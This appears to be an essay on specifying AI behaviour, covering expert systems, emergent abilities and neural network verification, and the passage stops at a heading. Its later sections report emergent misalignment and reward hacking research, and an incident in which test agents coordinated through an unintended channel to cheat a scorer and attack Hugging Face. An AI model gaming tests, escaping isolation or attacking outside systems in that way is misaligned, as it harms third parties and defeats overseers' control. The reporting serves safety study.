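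An error in a specification can make a proof worthless. Theorem Labs' researchers had to define when a translated statement is equivalent to the original. Under one natural mathematical definition, all true statements are equivalent, so a model could have translated "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and proved the translation valid. They noticed this and chose a stricter definition. Other specification errors have reached real products. The cyber-resilience essay cites a 2024 study that found ten in software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon.

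Theorem Labs hopes to avoid writing a separate specification for every program. When developers translate a program into another language or make it faster, the old program can serve as the specification. One general rule, that the new program must do the same thing as the old one, then covers any number of programs. This approach works well if the old program is right, but a faithful translation also preserves the old program's mistakes. When a program does something new, no old program can serve as its specification.

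Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is still much easier than writing a proof by hand, and that AI could help by translating between ordinary language and formal statements. He acknowledges that the translation may lose some meaning. Someone therefore has to read the formal version and decide whether it matches what they want. Milnes (2026), in *APAS-VERUS*, describes using AI to write and verify all 121 variants of the algorithms in a textbook, and says the bottleneck is now the time it takes to review the code and proofs.

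For some requirements, that review would be short. The owner of an email agent could ask for a proof that the code controlling her mailbox never deletes a message from anyone in her address book, and she could check the formal statement in a few minutes. If she also wanted every reply to be tactful, she would first have to define tact precisely enough for a proof assistant, and cheaper proofs would not help her do that.

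## AI systems whose rules are written by hand

The seL4 team could write a specification quickly because kernels were already well understood. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers hoped to specify human expertise in a similar way. They asked specialists how they made decisions and turned the answers into rules for programs called expert systems. No one has come closer to building an intelligent system with fully specified behaviour, so these programs are useful evidence of what such a system can do and how much work it takes to maintain.

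### How a rule-based system reaches a conclusion

An expert system has a set of if-then rules and a working memory, which is a list of facts about the case at hand. The program finds a rule whose conditions match the facts, carries out the rule's action, which usually adds or changes a fact, and then repeats the process. Suppose a computer manufacturer checks its orders with three rules:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add a controller.
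2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free one, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet has no free slots. Rule 1 adds a controller. Because there is no slot for it, rule 3 adds a second cabinet, and rule 2 then puts the controller there. No more rules match, so the program stops. The list of rules that fired completely explains why the customer has to pay for another cabinet.

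Suppose new cabinets have only one slot, and an engineer adds a fourth rule that puts a disk drive in any cabinet without one. The second cabinet gets a drive, the drive needs a controller, and the only slot is taken, so the program adds a third cabinet. The same happens with each new cabinet, so the order grows forever. Each of the four rules is readable and sensible, but together they produce a result nobody wanted.

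### XCON at Digital Equipment

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) needed a program like this for its VAX computers, since a typical order had about 90 components. Staff checked the orders by hand, and Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond* that many attempts to automate the work had failed. DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program R1 became known as XCON.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how McDermott wrote the program of that name. He spent five or six days learning from experts, read two manuals, and wrote fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers, enough to handle the simplest orders. Experts then spent four months pointing out mistakes in the program's output. For each mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible and either corrected it or split it in two. By June 1980 the program had 772 rules. In a formal test, six experts spent one to two hours on each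 of 50 orders and found 12 faulty pieces of knowledge.

XCON's builders learned what their rules did largely by running them. The program fired an average of 1,056 rules per order. On average, three different rules could directly follow any given rule, so more than 10³⁸¹ sequences of 800 firings were possible in principle. XCON still worked because the facts almost always determined an acceptable next step, and it rarely had to undo anything.

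The program was a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy, which would mean errors in 1,600 to 4,000 of them. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* puts the savings at $25 million a year. A text from the University of Auckland gives DEC's claim of about $40 million and says the system cost many millions to develop.

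Upkeep was harder. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later, and Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take it over. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 14 per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming so difficult to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

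The hand-written rules were only partly to blame for XCON's problems. DEC's products kept changing, and a trained model would have needed new examples too. AT&T's products sometimes changed almost as fast, but Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, found their hand-built system manageable. They deliberately wrote its product knowledge in a limited language that had no "not" and no full version of "or". These limits kept automatic reasoning practical, and the software could flag many contradictions before anyone used the system, a protection XCON's rules lacked. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on early expert systems, warns that hand-crafted expertise is nearly impossible to keep consistent if it grows large in small steps.

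Hand-written rules can also have unexpected benefits. DEC used another program, SID, to design most of the logic gates in the processor of its VAX 9000 computer. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, expert designers wrote SID's rules, some of which contradicted each other, but the combined rules often produced better designs than the experts could. If so, SID had an ability that none of the experts had, even though they wrote every rule.

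### Cyc and the rules of common sense

XCON contained only knowledge about computer orders. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that people rely on everywhere. Lenat (1995) gives as examples of its assertions that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. An inference engine, a program that draws logical conclusions, combines such assertions to answer questions.

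*CYC* reports that the project had about a million hand-written assertions after 100 person-years of work. *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, puts the totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. At 1,760 working hours a year, each assertion took an average of about 11 minutes in the first period and 7 minutes overall. Writing down a piece of common sense took little time, but nobody knew how many pieces would be enough.

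Many of the rules also have exceptions. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) note that even the rule that everyone has an older biological mother must fail somewhere, or there would have been infinitely many people. They add that inference is normally much too slow in a logical language that can express anything people can say in English. They report that Cyc overcame this problem and could reason in real time, though Lenat was describing his own system. Cyc's great advantage was that a user could trace every step of an argument and the source of every fact.

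Cyc had some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc detected a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence.

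Cyc is a weaker test of hand-written rules than its size suggests. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm, possibly because it was a closed system. Outsiders could neither build on it nor easily check its makers' claims. But by 2023 Lenat himself thought a trustworthy general AI would have to combine systems like Cyc with language models.

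### Hand-written and learned systems on the same task

Chess allows a fair comparison because nobody disputes who won. In *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) matched their program AlphaZero against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Stockfish scored positions with a formula written by programmers, which gave credit for features such as a well-protected king. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, but had the advantage of specialised chips.

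Stockfish's own development avoids that problem. In 2020 its developers kept their hand-written search, which explores possible moves, but added a small neural network to judge positions. They reported that the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against the previous version as it lost. In 2024 they removed the old hand-written formula for judging positions. The programmers' knowledge still contributed, because the first networks had learned from Stockfish's own scores. The rules of chess are still written by hand, since programmers can completely specify what makes a move legal, though not what makes a position good.

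In translation, hand-built systems fell behind earlier. NIST's 2005 evaluation included Systran, which was based on hand-written rules, and a statistical system from Google that had learned from existing translations. NIST scored them with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones. Google's system scored 0.51 from Arabic to English, and Systran scored 0.11.

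The real difference was probably smaller. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, found that BLEU greatly underrated Systran. Human judges preferred its translations to those of a statistical system with a higher BLEU score. But the hand-written approach didn't last, and in 2016 Systran launched its own neural translation system.

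### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument is roughly this:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Writing human knowledge into a system helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from more computation.
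4. Therefore, search and learning eventually overtake hand-written knowledge.

The third premise is a generalisation from history, which Sutton supports with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He also thinks the contents of minds are too complex for researchers to write down in any simple way. If he is right, trying to specify general intelligence completely is hopeless.

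The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed a few days later in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that people still put knowledge into learned systems. For example, image-recognition networks work well partly because engineers designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. This is a good objection to the claim that human knowledge doesn't help. But it is of little use to anyone who wants to specify a system's behaviour, because the engineers specified only the network's structure, not what it would recognise.

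Sutton's argument is also about performance rather than reliability. Hand-specified software still runs systems where mistakes could kill people. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has carried passengers in driverless trains since 1998. Engineers developed its safety-critical software, about 86,000 lines of code, together with a proof that it met its specification. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) reports that later tests found no errors in that software. In 2003, Patrick Cousot and colleagues used an automatic tool to prove that the Airbus A340's main flight-control program, which has 132,000 lines, would never divide by zero or make similar errors. That guarantee is much weaker than seL4's, which helps explain why a tool could prove it without human help.

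These successes are consistent with Sutton's argument. Engineers can state precisely that two trains must never occupy the same section of track, and more computation won't improve a rule that is already right.

Solving equations is a mixed case. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a network to find integrals. It solved over 99% of their test problems, while Mathematica, a largely hand-written program, solved 84% within a limit of 30 seconds. The test favoured the network, because Lample and Charton generated the problems by the same method as its training examples. Anyone can check an integral by differentiating it, so a user need not trust either program.

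Hybrid systems combine hand-written rules with a learned model. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, in which a program applies hand-written rules of geometry until it gets stuck. A language model then suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the program tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the rules alone solved 14, the rules with hand-written hints for extra points solved 18, and the rules with the language model solved 25. A strange suggestion from the model can only waste time, because every step of the finished proof follows from the rules.

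### Programs written by language models

AlphaGeometry still needs its trained model whenever it runs. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, proposes replacing the trained network with an ordinary program before the system is used. Developers would train a network until it had learned a skill. Other AI tools would then extract what it had learned, rewrite it as a program and prove that the program meets a specification. A simple checker would verify the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the network or the tools.

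The first tests of the extraction step were small. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically turned 32 of the networks into short Python programs. GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks without a network to start from. Together, the two methods solved 43 tasks.

Later work has mostly skipped the network and asked language models to write the program directly. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. One resulting program helps decide which of Google's computers run which jobs. It is a formula of a few lines, based on how much processing power and memory a job needs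 and how much each machine has free. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go unused. The researchers preferred it to a trained model partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tried a similar exchange in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They had a language model write the rules of a game as a program, then used ordinary search to choose the moves. In 9 of 10 games, this method matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly.

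Neither project proved its programs correct. To test whether language models could do this, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave them thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Most of the programs were short, and people or other tools had already supplied the specifications. Milnes (2026) likewise verified textbook algorithms for tasks that computer scientists had defined long before.

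This approach has made the most progress where someone already had a specification or a reliable score. A score gives less assurance than a specification, because a program can do well on a test and badly in cases the test leaves out. There may also be no short program that does the task. Anyone can write out a neural network's arithmetic as a very long program, but that program would be no easier to understand than the network.

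### Which tasks have become explicit programs

Sorting, tax calculations, train signalling and the rules of games suit explicit programs because people can say exactly what counts as a correct result. Job scheduling and chess are harder because nobody can define the best choice in advance, even though the rules are clear and the results are easy to score. A short formula turned out to work well for scheduling, but the strongest chess programs still need a neural network.

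Translation, conversation and recognising what is in a picture have proved hard to do with hand-written rules. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which tested programs on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, the winning neural network had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which relied on visual features that people had designed, had an error rate of 26.2%. No one has since published a readable set of rules that comes close to the best networks, and nobody knows whether a short one exists.

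Weather forecasting shows that knowing a system's rules does not always give the best predictions. Physicists have understood the main equations of the atmosphere for more than a century, and forecasters run hand-written programs that solve them approximately. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on past weather that beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But the network also depended on hand-written programs, because its training data came from a physics-based model that forecasters had used to fill gaps in decades of observations.

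## Abilities and behaviour that training produces unasked

Nobody has written rules that match a large trained model at translation, conversation or image recognition, so developers train models to do these things. Training usually also produces abilities and behaviour they didn't seek. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and fine-tuning on one narrow task has changed how models answer unrelated questions. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents organised an attack that nobody had asked for. Such cases could mean that emergence is unavoidable in complex AI, or just that developers do not yet know how to prevent it.

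### The sudden jump in addition

The earlier three-digit addition scores of about 1%, 8% and 80% came from versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses these scores to illustrate a paradox. A model's average loss falls so regularly as it grows that developers can calculate what it will cost to reach a given loss, but they cannot tell which tasks the model will then be able to do. The paper compares this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a particular day than for a season. Addition is a tiny part of the text a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss changes slowly.

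*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. One was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. Some ways of using models also helped only at large sizes. For example, prompting a model to write out intermediate steps before answering beat an ordinary prompt only from about 100 billion parameters, so anyone who had tried it only on small models would have seen no benefit.

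*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit only if all five are right, so the expected score is p⁵. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.08 to 0.59, while the expected number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p), falls only from 2 to 0.5.

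The same arithmetic makes the jump in addition look much less dramatic. If we treat each answer as three digits with an equal chance of being right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, but by only about 13 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion, where the score seemed to jump.

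Short tests exaggerate how suddenly abilities appear as models grow. A model that gets each token right 30% of the time would get only 0.24% of five-token answers right, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance at multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading that gives full marks or none.

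This explanation treats a model's tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge they are not really. A more serious problem is that some jumps remain under smoother measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, studied performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They measured the probability that models gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. On both measures, performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

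All-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a calculator that gets four digits in five right is useless. Schaeffer and colleagues don't object to such scores. They argue that improvements in them are predictable, because anyone who can extrapolate p from small models can also work out roughly when whole answers will become reliable.

### When identical training produces different abilities

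Training normally starts from random parameters and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Because large models are expensive to train, researchers usually train one model of each size and never learn what a different seed would have produced.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that could not. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size might see no progress as size increased and then a sudden jump, because the next run happened to succeed. The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match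 scoring with a continuous measure of error.

Their experiment on grammar shows where the variation comes from. Models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every question in the training data. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules produce different questions from "My unicorn that does sing can fly", and only the first rule's question is grammatical. Most of the larger models applied the correct rule every time, but some consistently applied the wrong one, even though they had the same training data and settings. Because the training examples fit both rules, the random seed determined which one a model learned.

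To test larger models, Zhao and colleagues took one with 500 million parameters, reset its last layers to random weights using 80 different seeds, and retrained each version on text that included some MMLU questions. Some of the resulting models scored close to zero because they had not learned to reply in the required format. Others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With a model three times as large, every run scored roughly 25% or more. Variation between seeds may therefore matter less in the largest models, but nobody has tested this by training one of them 80 times.

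In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout training, and compared models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

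In each successful run, the probability of the right token rose sharply between two snapshots, at an unpredictable time. Over the same interval, several attention heads, which select the earlier tokens that a model draws on, switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the tokens needed to copy the sequence. When Baherwani and colleagues imposed the new attention patterns on the previous snapshot, it gained most of the ability, so the change in attention explains most of the jump.

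Overall performance varies much less than this suggests. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined fifty Pythia runs and reports that training was largely stable and that average performance followed predictable trends. But models trained with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Two models can therefore do equally well overall while getting different questions right.

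### Forecasting abilities before training

Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, a developer would like to know what it will be able to do. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that developers can predict pretraining loss very well, but the evidence that they can predict specific capabilities is much less clear.

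Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks. For each, they considered whether performance y followed a simple curve as the model's perplexity x fell:

y = a × eᶜˣ + b

Here a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth and predictable improvement. On the others, as models got better at predicting text, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or had no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. One test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices.

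The figure of 39% is a share of tasks, so it does not measure how wrong a typical forecast would be. The error can be very large when seeds split into two groups. If half the runs score 0% and half score 100%, a developer who forecasts the average of 50% will be wrong by 50 percentage points every time. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting both the chance that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will perform.

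Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and forecasting may improve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a finding that two models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's loss on one set of text to predict its loss on another, and extrapolates to models trained with about twenty times as much computation. The GPT-3 model that got 80% of sums right took about 13 times as much computation to train as the one that got 8%, so a twentyfold range would have covered the jump, although a forecast of loss would still have to be turned into a forecast of correct sums.

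Some researchers instead look for warning signs during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this approach on 45 tiny transformers trained on an artificial language. Thirty could learn to copy repeated sequences, while the other fifteen could not because their data had no repetition or they had only one layer. The researchers watched for an internal pattern that tends to form before copying does. They expected it to form in the models without repetitive data too and cause false alarms, but it didn't. This is encouraging, but the method has not yet been tested on a case where the warning sign appears and the ability never follows. Forecasting one known ability in a two-layer network is also far easier than forecasting what a commercial model will do.

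All these methods require someone to name the ability first. Rushby's engineers had the same difficulty with property S, which they never thought to verify. Ganguli and colleagues warn that the makers and users of a large model may be unaware of most of what it can do. They give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose developers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but which players could get to discuss any topic with the right inputs.

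The research on sudden abilities does not show that developers must always be taken by surprise. Some jumps result from how the tests are scored, and others have a mechanism that researchers can identify. One of the studies that Berti and colleagues survey found that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. Before releasing a finished model, a developer can also test it for any ability she can name. Listing every ability in advance would be much harder for a model that learns from a large share of everything people have written, and better forecasting would not solve that problem.

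### How narrow fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour

Training can produce unplanned general tendencies as well as abilities. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the models open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as ones hostile to people, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

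*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect also depended on whether the context made the insecure code look like a betrayal of the user or a legitimate answer to the request.

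Other teams produced the effect with different models and data. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers did so in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. A very small change to a model's weights could be enough. The effect differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, because the fine-tuned models could still refuse directly harmful requests.

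These experimenters deliberately chose bad examples, which few companies would do. But *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that attributes a natural form of the effect to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend, is much harder for a company to avoid than a file of insecure code.

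### Why the change spreads

Fine-tuning on insecure code trains the model only to predict that code, and many different changes to its parameters would improve its predictions. One change might make the model write insecure code without changing its other behaviour, while another might make it behave like a malicious person in general. Both would fit the examples, as in the grammar experiment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that training produces the broad change because the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can find it more easily.

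The leading explanation of why models learn general malice more easily than a bad habit confined to code involves personas. A model trained to predict human writing has to predict the words of villains as well as helpful experts, and it appears to form internal features that represent different kinds of character. Fine-tuning on malicious examples can then strengthen an existing villainous feature, which may take less change than learning a new, narrower habit.

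In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. When the researchers artificially strengthened single features in normal models, up to 62% of the answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in the misaligned models brought the rate of misaligned answers back close to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection, and those most closely linked to the harmful features often contained stories about villains and domination.

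*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes an attempt to prevent the effect. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can represent a feature as a direction, v, in the space of possible activations. If v has length 1, the amount of the feature in an activation h is the dot product h · v, and the following calculation removes it:

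h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h · v is 3 and the result is (0, 4). The same principle applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers, and to the persona, which occupied several directions.

Fine-tuning on bad data normally led to misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the researchers removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0.0%, but when they removed the same directions from the weight updates instead, it was still 26.6%. Adding the persona to a model that had not been trained on bad data produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

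These experiments are strong evidence that the persona directions contribute to the misalignment, because adding them causes it and removing them prevents it. They do not show that other unwanted tendencies work in the same way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions produced much worse answers than others, and they could partly predict which ones from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They also tried several training schedules to find a narrower change that fitted the data equally well, but none gave clearly better behaviour for a similar training loss.

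Emergent misalignment looks preventable, at least in the cases that researchers have studied. Blocking the persona directions eliminated it in one set of experiments, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions another approach, penalising the model for changing its behaviour elsewhere while it learns the narrow task. But both approaches came after someone had discovered the problem, and a developer who had never heard of it would have had no reason to look for a villainous persona while teaching a model to write code.

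Tests may also fail to reveal the misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried diluting the bad data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and using prompts during training meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. The models behaved well on general tests but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled their original training. Relying on dilution is also risky, because in the work on persona directions, spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad misalignment worse.

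### Agents that organised themselves

Checking one model at a time can miss what happens when many copies run together. In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It intended each agent to work in isolation, but about 1,200 communicated with each other, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The main account of how they cooperated is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research.

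Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal service for installing software. One agent began leaving messages there. Within hours more than 50 had joined, and over the next few days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attack grew out of their joint effort to learn how the test would score their work.

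The agents developed a rough organisation without being instructed to. One became a major coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments during its active periods. METR sampled the records of 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it. Agents adopted words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared resources. Some recruited others for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks but provide information for the rest. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack took part in it, even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

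METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a lot of time. But agents got into conflicts, and the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Much of its work was unnecessary. The agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so a much simpler way of cheating would have worked.

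The investigation does not establish why the agents behaved like this. METR agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the enormous records. One unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, so the findings may not apply to others. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that OpenAI said agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Some of the cooperation may therefore have been a habit that training had rewarded. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations of such incidents to determine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly.

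The incident clearly shows that developers can fail to anticipate coordination among agents, but it is weak evidence that such coordination is unavoidable. The agents depended on a connection that OpenAI had not intended them to use, an example of what Kopetz and colleagues call a hidden channel. Strict partitioning is an old engineering remedy, and if it had been achieved here, the agents could not have organised themselves, whatever they had learned in training.

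Partitioning is less useful when agents are supposed to work together. The two book-pricing programs, each with one simple rule and access to the other's price, produced a result that neither seller wanted. Agents that can write messages, divide up work and persuade each other have far more ways to interact. Their developer could limit which agents may message which others, or what the group may do without a person's approval, but would have to choose those limits without knowing how the agents might organise themselves.

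## Proofs about learned models, and models built to be understood

OpenAI learned how its agents could organise themselves only after they had done it, and people discovered most other surprises in trained models in a similar way. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, and computer scientists can already prove some things about trained networks. Other researchers are training networks that people can understand, or putting provable limits around networks that people can't.

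### Following a range of inputs through a network

Suppose a trained network controls a heater. Its input x is the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, from 0 to 2, and its output y is the heater's power in kilowatts. In between are two ReLUs, the units that turn negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The owner wants to be sure that the power never exceeds 1.5 kilowatts. Testing a thousand temperatures would leave gaps between them, but interval propagation covers the whole range at once. If x is between 0 and 2, so is h₁. Since x − 1 is between −1 and 1, h₂ is between 0 and 1. These ranges put y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

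These limits are correct but wider than necessary. The power could reach 2 only if h₁ were 2 while h₂ was 0, which is impossible at any temperature because h₂ is 1 when x is 2. Interval propagation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently, although both depend on x. So the owner can't yet tell from these limits whether the heater is safe.

She can get tighter limits by dividing the range:

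| x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

No piece allows more than 1.5 kilowatts, so the network meets the specification at every temperature in the range, including those nobody has tested.

She can do better by keeping x in the formulas. When x is between 1 and 2, neither ReLU changes its input, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Two pieces are now enough to show that the power never exceeds 1 kilowatt. The best current tools combine these ideas by using straight lines to bound each unit's output and splitting the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that loose bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes", but says such methods work well in practice.

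### Collision avoidance for aircraft

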